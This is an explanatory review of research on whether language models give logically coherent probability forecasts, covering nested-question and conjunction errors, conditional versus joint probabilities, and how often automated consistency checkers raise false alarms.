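Most forecasters in the study answered 200 sets of questions from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news articles for each of ten checks. Paleka and colleagues print failure rates by check for three models. The "and" and "or" checks in the table use the limits from the first section, which include implications such as "A and B" implying A:

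| Check | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o mini, news | GPT-4o, questions for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| "And" | 24% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| "Or" | 48% | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| Equivalence | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |

The table counts only failures at the 0.01 threshold, so it leaves out smaller reversals. The last column comes from a separate set of questions and isn't directly comparable with the others. Two of the models, o1-mini and GPT-4o mini, answered the same news questions, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, did worse on every check in the table.

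The prompts may be part of the reason. o1-mini and GPT-4o received a prompt that asked for reasoning first and mistakenly told the model to give a small probability, rather than a large one, if NO is unlikely. GPT-4o mini received a shorter prompt without this instruction. It's unclear how much the mistake mattered, since the rest of the prompt explains the task correctly.

Implication has the lowest failure rate in three of the four columns, but it is easier to pass by luck. An equivalence check fails if the two probabilities differ too much in either direction, while an implication check fails in only one direction. A forecaster who ignored the relation and gave two noisy estimates of the same number would therefore fail implication checks half as often as equivalence checks. On the forecasting-site questions, o1-mini matches that ratio almost exactly, failing 27% of implication checks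 and 56% of equivalence checks. GPT-4o's rates of 7% and 37% are clearly better than that ratio, as are the results in the other two columns.

Even those results don't show that the models recognised the implications, since a rough idea of both probabilities is often enough to get the order right. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question will never put two probabilities in the wrong order.

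Paleka and colleagues also asked whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, for which lower is better. A positive correlation in this table means that forecasters with worse violations also made less accurate forecasts:

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
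|---|---|---|
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The best single check used conditional questions. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The implication check was a much weaker guide. It did about as well as the error rate on a general-knowledge exam, the college part of the MMLU benchmark, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

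These correlations are all uncertain. Paleka and colleagues plotted 14 forecasters for one set of questions and 12 for the other, and several are the same model with two different prompts. Even if we treat all 14 as independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.51 runs from about zero to 0.8. As they acknowledge, better models may be better at both tasks, in which case a low violation rate would mostly identify the better model.

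### Fifteen models and the stock market

The models in those tests date from 2024. Andrews and Sarkar tested newer ones, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions whose relations need no checking. They gave a model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise. The ranges depended on how much the stock usually moved.

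Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "a small rise" or "any rise", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. These events have 36 one-way implications and seven complementary pairs between them, all of which hold by construction.

The basic test covered 100 combinations of stock and date. The models received each question in a separate session and had to answer to four decimal places. About 95% of the study's 365,100 answers come from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that Andrews and Sarkar used for the more detailed experiments. The other 14 models answered 1,400 questions each.

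GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, was the least coherent, at 0.199. On an average day, even the best possible repair had to move at least one of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by 0.2 percentage points and at least one of Mistral's by 20. For a nested pair, Mistral's figure would correspond to a 40-point reversal, such as 70% for the narrower question and 30% for the broader one.

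GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes were small, but they weren't just rounding errors. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, and the profit was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 combinations. It reached 0.01 for only six. A profit of 0.01 from a nested pair means a reversal of 2 percentage points, which would fall below Paleka and colleagues' threshold unless the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

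The profit measures overall coherence, so it includes mistakes unrelated to order. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a small fall 40.00%, a small rise 38.33% and "a small fall or a small rise" 81.67%. Both narrow events have lower probabilities than the broad one, as nesting requires. But their probabilities add up to 78.33%, and a bettor could exploit the gap of about 3.3 points. Because three bets share the stake, the profit is a third of the gap, about 0.011. We therefore can't tell from the average profits how often the models broke an implication.

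Another experiment suggests that sums are harder for models than order. Each set had eight questions: four about which range stock A would end up in, and four about stocks A and B together. In half of the sets, each joint question belonged to a different range of A. For example, "stock A has a large rise and stock B has a small fall" was nested inside "stock A has a large rise", with no other logical link between the two. In the other half, the four joint questions covered every way A could end up in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. The guaranteed profit was about 0.001 higher in the sets with this extra sum, and 0.002 higher in a similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks. These differences are small, but GPT-OSS-120B's average in the basic test was only 0.002.

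More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91, far stronger than Paleka and colleagues found for implication. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models also finished training after the dates in question, so they may have seen the results, though GPT-OSS-120B came out before the first of those dates.

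### A phone battery at 70%

Small changes to the prompt can make a model much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added a sentence from an imaginary user to each question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the seven sentences increased the guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user claimed to know little about forecasting but have a gut feeling of around 70%, and when the user claimed to feel optimistic.

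A stray number like this may do less harm to nested questions than to other kinds. Suppose it pulls every answer halfway towards 70%. An event at 30% moves to 50% while its complement stays at 70%, so the two add to 120%. A nested pair at 30% and 48% moves to 50% and 59%, still in the right order. The order can break if the number affects one question more than the other, and the published averages don't separate equal effects from unequal ones.

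Relevant information didn't always help either. The model's forecasts became more coherent when the prompt stated how many of the 60 returns fell into each range. They became less coherent when the prompt named the company, added a news headline, or told the model to count the returns itself, start from those proportions and then use its judgment. A possible reason is that the model can adjust each answer differently when it uses its judgment, whereas a fixed table of frequencies gives all the answers the same basis.

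Random variation between runs explains little of this incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same question five times, 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging them improved coherence only slightly. Most of the mistakes must come from differences between the questions, such as asking whether a value "falls in this range" or "does not fall in this range".

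### Separate chats and one shared chat

Stock returns are unusual because each prompt contains the data needed for a reasonable forecast. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested coherence on political, economic and other events, using questions from ForecastBench, as Yuan and colleagues did. ForecastBench scores forecasts against actual outcomes, so Filbry and colleagues had to write the related questions themselves.

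They wrote ten nested series, each with six thresholds. One asks whether Russia will control at least 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of the Donbas region at the end of October 2026. They also wrote ten pairs of complementary questions and ten pairs of equivalent ones. Three models answered all 30 sets: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which doesn't reason before answering.

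In separate chats, the models broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and relation. Here are some of the reversals that the paper lists, with their scores on Paleka and colleagues' measure:

| Model | Broader question | Narrower question | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas: 60% | At least 75%: 80% | 0.049 |
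| Gemma 4 31B | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas: 70% | At least 75%: 80% | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia's shares close below $150 in 2026: 80% | Below $140: 90% | 0.020 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia's shares close below $140 in 2026: 30% | Below $130: 60% | 0.095 |

These mistakes are large enough to fail the 0.01 threshold, but the overall rates include much smaller ones. Filbry and colleagues count any reversal, because a bettor can turn even a tiny one into a large profit by betting more. A narrower question at 50% and a broader one at 49% would count as a violation in their study but pass in Paleka and colleagues'. A series of six questions also has many chances to fail. If each of the five neighbouring pairs had an independent 10% chance of a reversal, 41% of the series would contain at least one. This largely explains why the failure rates look so much worse than the 7% to 27%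 for single implications in the earlier study.

The models did far better when all the questions in a set came in one chat, with the earlier questions and answers still visible. Gemini broke the rule in three of the 30 sets and Gemma in one. Qwen also improved markedly. These counts cover all three relations, so they are not failure rates for nested questions alone.

The samples are also very small. With three failures in 30, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's true rate runs from 2% to 27%. For Gemma, it runs from just above zero to 17%. There were only ten nested series, and a model that breaks the rule in 26% of them on average would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in ten. The drop from more than half to a tenth or less is too large to be luck, but the data can't show which model is better or how close to perfect either is.

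Some of the other sets also contain mistakes. In one pair, "Will Elon Musk be removed as the Chief Executive Officer of Tesla before 2027?" is meant to be the complement of whether he will still be in the job on 1 January 2027. If he resigned, both could resolve NO, so a forecaster could reasonably give them probabilities that add up to less than 100%. In another pair, courts "blocking" restrictions on postal ballots is meant to be equivalent to courts "striking down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's forecasts of 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down are sensible, but the paper lists them as a violation. The nested series are more reliable because only the threshold changes within each one.

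### Knowing the rule or matching the numbers

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no "persistent common representation" of the event that carries over from one chat to the next. Within a single chat, the earlier answers serve as that representation. Alternatively, the model may have no stable estimate for the event at all, and may only be generating each new number to fit the earlier ones in the chat.

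The test's design makes it easy for a model to give consistent numbers. Every nested series runs from the broadest question to the narrowest, so a model that lowers its answer a little each time will pass all ten without working out which question implies which. For equivalent questions, it can repeat its last answer, and for complementary ones it can subtract from 100%. This requires some knowledge of probability, but not a consistent estimate of what will happen in Donbas.

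The separate-chat answers suggest that there often isn't one. A model answering the first question in a shared chat has no earlier answers to look at, just as in a separate chat. If Gemini's listed answers are typical, it would start at about 60% in a chat that begins with "at least 70% of Donbas", and to stay coherent it could then give "at least 75%" no more than 60%. In a chat that begins with "at least 75%", it would start at about 80% and would then have to give "at least 70%" 80% or more. Both chats could be coherent throughout, but their answers to each question would differ by at least 20 points.

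The lack of memory between chats can't fully explain this, because GPT-OSS-120B had no memory between questions in the basic stock test either, and its answers there were nearly consistent. The difference may be that every stock prompt contained the same 60 returns, so the model could work out each probability from the same data. For a question about Donbas, it has to estimate from general knowledge, and changing the threshold seems to shift that estimate by more than the change justifies.

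There is better evidence that models can apply the rules when they see the questions together. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 events in one prompt, in random order, and its guaranteed profit fell almost to the level expected from rounding. Lowering each answer a little wouldn't have worked, because broad and narrow events were mixed. The simplest way to get all 14 right is to choose a probability for each of the four ranges and add them up.

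Asking related questions together doesn't always make a model's probabilities more consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about an event and its complement in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell. When they paired events that overlapped or excluded each other, with neither nested in the other, it rose above the level for questions asked separately. A second question seems to help when its relation to the first is obvious or when the prompt includes the whole set of questions. Otherwise, it can distract the model.

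That experiment used one model and one kind of event, so it can't establish how Gemini and Gemma produced their answers. Neither study compares the accuracy of forecasts from shared and separate prompts. That comparison would help, because a shared prompt should make forecasts more accurate if it gives the model a better overall picture of the event, but might not if it only makes the numbers agree. An easier test would be to repeat Filbry and colleagues' series with the narrowest question first. If the model has a stable view of the event, the six probabilities should be about the same in either order.

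## Do models get "and" and "if" probabilities right?

A question that joins two claims with "and" is nested inside the question about either claim alone, even when there are no thresholds or deadlines. "Talarico wins and more than half of registered Texans vote" implies "Talarico wins", so it can't be more probable. Psychologists call rating it higher the conjunction fallacy. When language models give each statement a probability, they now make this mistake less often than people do, but one model that had to choose between such statements was wrong about half the time. "If" causes different problems, because a question that contains it may ask for a conditional probability, a joint probability, an implication or a causal effect.

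### The feminist bank teller

The best-known example involves an imaginary woman called Linda, whose description fits the stereotype of a feminist. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people consistently rated her as more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, so this is the same mistake as rating a win by 5 points as more likely than a win.

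Early language models also committed the conjunction fallacy. GPT-3 got the Linda problem wrong, according to the review of earlier work in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probabilities often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's.

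Newer models do better. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five of them on ten sets of conjunction questions. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no conjunction errors, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors in 5% of comparisons and Mistral Large in 10%. The rates for individual languages are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each model was tested on only about 20 comparisons per language. If so, a model with no errors could still have a true error rate of up to 14%.

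In a larger study, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions that Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 rated the joint event above at least one of its parts in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. In more than a third of their errors, people rated the joint event above both parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

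The setup probably made GPT-5 look worse than it is in ordinary use. The model had to play the part of 553 real participants, give first impressions and answer as if the result weren't known. It could also see only its last seven answers. The questions about single states came first, so it could no longer see its answers to them when it reached most of the joint questions.

Many of the errors may also have been small. On average, GPT-5 gave Trump about a 68% chance of winning Ohio and a 91% chance of winning Missouri. Missouri is more Republican, so Trump would almost certainly win it if he won Ohio, and the probability of his winning both should be just below 68%. Suppose the true gap between the probabilities of winning both states and winning Ohio is 1 point, and each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. GPT-5 would then rate winning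 both as more likely than winning Ohio about 41% of the time. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) uses this kind of random variation to explain the conjunction fallacy in people.

GPT-5 made errors on "or", rating "A or B" below A, as often as it made errors on "and". Across the simulated participants, the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both. One possibility is that GPT-5 makes the probabilities of opposites add up to 100%. "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is false exactly when Biden wins both, so a model that does this and rates "Biden wins both" too high will rate "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" too low by the same amount. For single states, GPT-5's probabilities for opposite outcomes did add up to almost exactly 100%.

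### Right 500 times, then wrong 500 times

Jev, a model made by TypeSafe, takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option rather than writing text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original version of the task. On an edited version, it chose wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

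Five hundred responses to one prompt show that an answer is stable but provide little evidence about other prompts, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of these responses. It was always right in 11 scenarios and always wrong in nine. Accuracy also varied with the order of the options, from 40% when the joint statement came first to 52% when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the order changed accuracy from 0% to 100%.

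Jev did much better when it judged statements one at a time. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. "The label is neutral" therefore implies "the label is not contradiction", so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. Jev broke this rule by more than 5 percentage points in 8.4% of checks. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, did so in 14.5%. The paper based Qwen's probabilities on how likely its first word was to be "yes".

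Jev did worse on rules that require probabilities to add up to an exact total. As in the last section, these rules are harder to satisfy by luck than an implication. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average, and its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a total of 100% by an average of 6 points. Qwen's missed by an average of 29 points, or 12 when it wrote its probabilities out. Based on its first-word probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

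Jev's results in the two studies differ partly because the labels had no stereotypes to mislead it, whereas a personal description can make the activist group sound very likely. The choice format may also have contributed. Jev divides 100% between its options, which makes sense when only one can be true, as with "Talarico wins" and "Paxton wins". But "works in a bank" and "works in a bank and belongs to an activist group" can both be true.

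### Memory and loose readings

A model could pass the original task because it has seen the Linda problem many times in training. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found good evidence of this kind of memorisation in other puzzles. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can't all end up the same colour with these numbers, but they can if there are 15 purple ones, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, turning both maroon.

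OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the original puzzles but only 74% of the easy versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94% to 63%. The models often repeated parts of the original solutions. When Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings, such as football fans instead of chameleons, every model they tested did better. The familiar wording had led the models to the old answer even though they could do the reasoning.

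The evidence that Jev remembered the original conjunction task is weaker, and Imperatrice and colleagues don't claim that it did. Jev was right in about 46% of responses to the 30 new scenarios, and for most scenarios its responses were either all right or all wrong. If the original and edited tasks were two more scenarios of that kind, Jev would have about a 25% chance of getting the original right and the edited one wrong. Memory also can't explain why Jev always got 11 of the new scenarios right.

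Jhang avoided familiar wording by writing new items. In one, Tomasz is a keen birdwatcher, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that he is both a long-haul truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its high reasoning setting) on average gave the joint statement a lower probability than the less likely of its two parts, even when they gave the two probabilities in separate chats. These averages can hide individual errors, but they show no general tendency to overrate joint statements about people like Tomasz.

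Some errors on the Linda problem may come from reading the question in a reasonable but non-literal way. Next to "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller", the statement "Linda is a bank teller" can seem to mean that she is not a feminist. The two statements would then exclude each other, and either could be more probable. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) includes a similar explanation, that people understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters. It also describes an experiment in which paying people for correct answers cut the error rate from 58% to 33%, so at least some errors seem to come from lack of effort. But another study found that neither payment nor feedback helped unless the problem was simplified.

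This plausibly explains some of Jev's wrong choices, since the two options appeared side by side. It is less convincing for models that give numbers. If the contrast between the statements caused the error, asking about them separately should help, but Jhang found the opposite. In GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the joint statement's probability minus that of its less likely half was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher in separate chats than in a shared one. A shared chat also made it easier to keep the numbers in order in the earlier results for nested questions.

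The excuse is even weaker for forecast questions because they have resolution criteria. "Talarico wins" resolves YES whatever the turnout, so the criteria give no reason to interpret it as "Talarico wins but turnout is low".

### Four meanings of "if"

Suppose a forecaster gives Talarico a 60% chance of winning and a 24% chance of winning by at least 5 points. A question that connects the two with "if" could have four different meanings, and some of the answers change when we swap the two parts:

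| Meaning | If he wins, does he win by at least 5? | If he wins by at least 5, does he win? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: how likely is the second part, given the first? | 0.24 / 0.60 = 40% | 0.24 / 0.24 = 100% |
| Joint probability: how likely are both? | 24% | 24% |
| Implication: does the first part guarantee the second? | No, he could win by 3 | Yes |
| Cause: does the first part bring about the second? | No | No |

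There is no causal link in either direction, because the same vote count settles both parts.

The conditional probability comes from dividing the joint probability by that of the condition:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

P(B given A) can't be lower than P(A and B), because P(A) is at most 1. But P(B given A) can be higher or lower than P(B), depending on whether A makes B more or less likely. A model that treats "given" as "and" will therefore wrongly flag sound forecasts as inconsistent. For example, the 100% in the top right of the table would look too high beside the 60% for a win, because a joint event can't be more probable than one of its parts.

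People confuse these meanings too. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) lists a tendency to treat P(A given B) and P(B given A) as equal, which in this example would mean confusing 100% with 40%. It also describes a problem where people's median estimate was 0.12 for a conditional probability and 0.18 for the corresponding joint probability, although the conditional probability can't be lower than the joint one.

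### When the condition doesn't happen

On a forecasting site, "If Talarico wins, will he win by at least 5 points?" is usually a conditional question, which is void if he loses. In elementary logic, "if he wins, he wins by at least 5" is a claim that is false only when he wins by less than 5. A loss makes the claim true, because nothing has contradicted it:

| Result | Probability | Conditional question | "He wins and wins by at least 5" | "If he wins, he wins by at least 5" |
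|---|---|---|---|---|
| He loses | 40% | Void | NO | True |
| He wins by less than 5 | 36% | NO | NO | False |
| He wins by 5 or more | 24% | YES | YES | True |

The joint statement has a probability of 24%, and the logical claim has a probability of 40% + 24% = 64%. The conditional question can be priced as a share that costs p, pays $1 on YES and nothing on NO, and refunds the buyer if the question is void. Its average payout is 0.24 + 0.40p, so the price is fair when p = 0.24 + 0.40p. This gives p = 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40, the conditional probability.

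The difference is largest when the condition is unlikely. If A has a 1% chance of happening and B would then have a 50% chance, the answer to the conditional question is 50%, but the claim "if A, then B" has a 99.5% probability of being true. A model that confused the two would be almost certain about B given any very unlikely condition. The claim can also turn out to be true without A implying B, because implication requires the middle row of the table to be impossible.

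### Evidence and causes

Conditional probabilities also describe how a forecast should respond to new evidence. Cho and Koshiyama tested their five models on series of four scenarios, in which the evidence in one direction grew stronger. In English, the models' answers moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the steps, compared with about 50% for random answers. Three of the models also answered in nine other languages, and the worst result was 47%, for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese.

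Cho and Koshiyama count these reversals as violations of probability theory and suggest that training corrects one-step rules, such as the conjunction rule, more easily than reasoning over a series. However, the two results aren't directly comparable. The conjunction rule follows from logic alone, and a model's answers can often satisfy it by chance. A reversal is usually a poor forecast, but no law of probability determines which of two probabilities based on different evidence must be higher.

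A condition can be strong evidence for an outcome without causing it. Central banks often cut interest rates because the economy is weakening, so a recession may be more likely in years when they cut rates, even if the cuts help prevent one. A conditional forecast question is normally about what to expect if we observe the cut, not what the cut would cause.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models could tell the two apart. One problem gives the records of 300 batteries and asks how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever production line it came from:

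| Production line | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 110 of 139 kept capacity | 3 of 23 |
| Newer | 22 of 57 | 36 of 81 |

Of all the slowly charged batteries, 132 of 196 kept their capacity, or 67%. But technicians had used slow charging mainly on the older line, where it worked better. To estimate the effect of charging every battery slowly, we have to weight the two lines by their shares of all 300 batteries, 54% and 46%:

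0.54 × 110/139 + 0.46 × 22/57 = 0.605

DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake with fast charging, answering 0.375 instead of 0.275. Both models got every part of the calculation right when Potash asked for each one separately. These were the only clear failures in 70 checks of this kind, so the models usually made the distinction when the problem spelled it out.

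### Putting the cases back together

If we know how likely an event is in each possible case, and how likely each case is, we can calculate its overall probability. This is the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(case 1) × P(X given case 1) + P(case 2) × P(X given case 2) + …

For Talarico, the chance of a win by at least 5 points is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.24. The cases here are a win and a loss, but Potash mainly used cases that a model has to infer. In one problem, the model must estimate the chance that a textile plant will close, given reports from several newspapers. Each newspaper can be careful or careless, and its past record is evidence of which. Based on the numbers in the problem, there is a 25.8% chance that one of the newspapers is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it isn't, so the overall chance is 30.7%.

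Each model answered every question in a separate chat. Potash then compared its direct answer for the event with the answer calculated from its own cases, and measured the gap in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A gap of 0.08 separates 50% from 52%, and a gap of 0.37 separates 50% from 59%. Some problems came in three wordings, to distinguish random variation from gaps that persisted however the question was phrased:

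| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap is calculated from a smaller set of problems and gives more weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap. It was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's inconsistencies mostly change with the wording. Averaging several answers should therefore reduce GLM's inconsistencies, while most of Gemini's would remain.

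All the models were nearly consistent on the synthetic problems that stated every number. They did worst on problems that described the evidence in words and asked about several linked claims joined by "and", where the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. On problems with joined claims, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its cases implied, as the conjunction fallacy would predict, but Gemini's tended to be lower. More reasoning didn't seem to help. The two models with the smallest average gaps wrote the least, and when a model answered different wordings of the same problem, longer reasoning wasn't associated with a smaller gap.

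In all seven models, answers tended to be less accurate when the gap was larger, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly unavoidable, because when two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. But the gap doesn't show which one. The answer calculated from the cases was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model.

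## How often do models report an inconsistency that is not there?

A model that checks forecasts can raise a false alarm by misjudging the relation between two questions or by misreading the numbers. Nobody seems to have given a model compatible probabilities for forecast questions and counted how often it called them inconsistent. The closest evidence comes from models that look for errors and contradictions in encyclopedias, policies, engineering requirements, code and stories. The share of their reports that were correct ranges from about a tenth to nearly all, and much of that variation depends on how common real problems were in the material.

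### Four causes of false alarms

Each of these pairs of forecasts could trigger a false alarm for a different reason:

| Cause | Forecasts | The checker's objection | Why it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relation doesn't hold | Talarico wins: 55%. Democrats win a Senate majority: 50% | Winning Texas would give Democrats the majority | They could win Texas and lose elsewhere |
| The checker reads the relation backwards | A prime minister stays in office through 28 February: 90%. Through 31 March: 80% | The later date should be more likely | Anyone who stays through March also stays through February |
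| The forecasts use different information | On 1 October, Talarico wins: 45%. On 20 October, he wins by at least 1 point: 52% | The narrower question has the higher probability | News in between may have raised both probabilities |
| The gap is within noise or rounding | Talarico wins: 50%. He wins by at least 1 point: 51% | The narrower question has the higher probability | Each answer may vary by a few points |

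The rules of coherence apply to probabilities that one forecaster holds at one time. In the October example, good polls might have raised the chance of a win to 57% by 20 October, which is consistent with 52% for the margin. Someone who bought YES on the win question on 1 October and NO on the margin question on 20 October would have locked in a profit, but only because the news was good for Talarico. Bad news would have reduced the value of the first bet, so no plan made on 1 October could guarantee a gain. A checker can make the same mistake with market prices if one price comes from a trade several hours old. Forecasts from two people can also look incoherent when the people simply disagree.

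A checker is correct if it reports only that the 1-point reversal breaks the rule. Concluding that the forecaster has misunderstood the relation is a false alarm, because random error can also produce a reversal this small. Suppose the forecaster's underlying estimates are 52% and 51%, in the right order, and each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The answers would be in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

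Rounding two nested forecasts to the nearest percent can make them equal but can't reverse their order. The order can reverse if the forecaster rounds them differently, for example by reporting the broader question's 52% as "about 50%" but the narrower question's 51% exactly. Rounding can also stop probabilities from adding up to 100%, as when three equally likely outcomes are each reported as 33% and total 99%.

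Forecasts can also be surprising without being inconsistent. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning a state and a 50% chance of winning it by at least 3 points leaves only 5% for a narrower win, which is odd in a close race. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the margin followed a normal distribution, its standard deviation would have to be about 24 points. With a more realistic standard deviation of 6 points, a 55% chance of winning would imply a 35% chance of winning by at least 3. The forecasts are still coherent, so a checker should not call them a contradiction, but it should point out the 5% and ask whether the forecaster believes it.

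### Why most reports can be wrong

Even an accurate checker will produce mostly false alarms if real relations are rare enough. As an illustration, take the 46,360 pairs of election-day markets that Saguillo and colleagues compared, and suppose that the 13 they accepted are the only real relations. Suppose also that a checker finds 95% of real relations and wrongly reports 2% of the other pairs. Both of these rates are invented:

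| | Real relation | No relation |
|---|---|---|
| Checker reports a relation | 12 | 927 |
| Checker reports nothing | 1 | 45,420 |

Only about 1.3% of the 939 reports would be right. That share is the checker's precision, and the 95% is its recall. If a fraction r of all pairs have a real relation,

precision = (r × recall) / (r × recall + (1 − r) × false-positive rate)

For half of the reports to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one pair in 3,750. The share of correct reports also depends heavily on the number of real relations, and 13 is too low because the strict definition behind it excludes one-way implications. With 1,300 real relations and no change in the false-positive rate, 58% of the checker's reports would be right.

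Tests often hide this problem because they contain many real cases. If half of the pairs were related, 98% of the same checker's reports would be right. On one set of questions in *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini found 97% of the conflicts between sources and wrongly reported a conflict in 14% of the cases without one. Even so, 97% of its reports were right, because about 82% of the cases contained a conflict, judging by the published accuracy figures. If only 1% had contained one, about 7% of its reports would have been right at the same error rates.

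A filter that takes little compute and discards most unrelated pairs can greatly increase the share of reports that are right. If it reduced the 46,360 pairs to 1,000 and kept 12 of the 13 real relations, the checker would make about 11 true reports and 20 false ones, so 37% of its reports would be right. But a filter tends to keep the pairs that look most alike, which may be harder to judge. If the false-positive rate among them were 10% instead of 2%, only about 10% of the reports would be right.

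In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) tested a filter in a system that warns users when a new document contradicts an older one. Their test documents contained 860 passages, or about 369,000 pairs. The filter compared the passages' meanings using embeddings and sent only 617 pairs to GPT-4o mini to judge. Of these, 36% were real conflicts. GPT-4o mini found 79% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged nine of the 396 pairs that did not conflict, so 95% of its reports were right. If it had wrongly flagged the same share of all 369,000 pairs, it would have produced more than 8,000 false alarms.

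Filtering can also discard contradictions. In that test, the filter lost almost none, because the conflicting passages were nearly identical apart from a name or number. It would have discarded 16% of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, which different people had worded independently. For prediction markets, Gebele and Matthes found that embeddings placed equivalent questions closest together and one-way implications slightly further apart, so a filter that is too strict would probably lose implications first.

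### What people found when they checked the reports

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for anything that contradicts a given fact. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of these were real contradictions. The other 21 reports were wrong. CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the facts without a confirmed contradiction, but nearly half of its reports were wrong because real contradictions were about equally rare.

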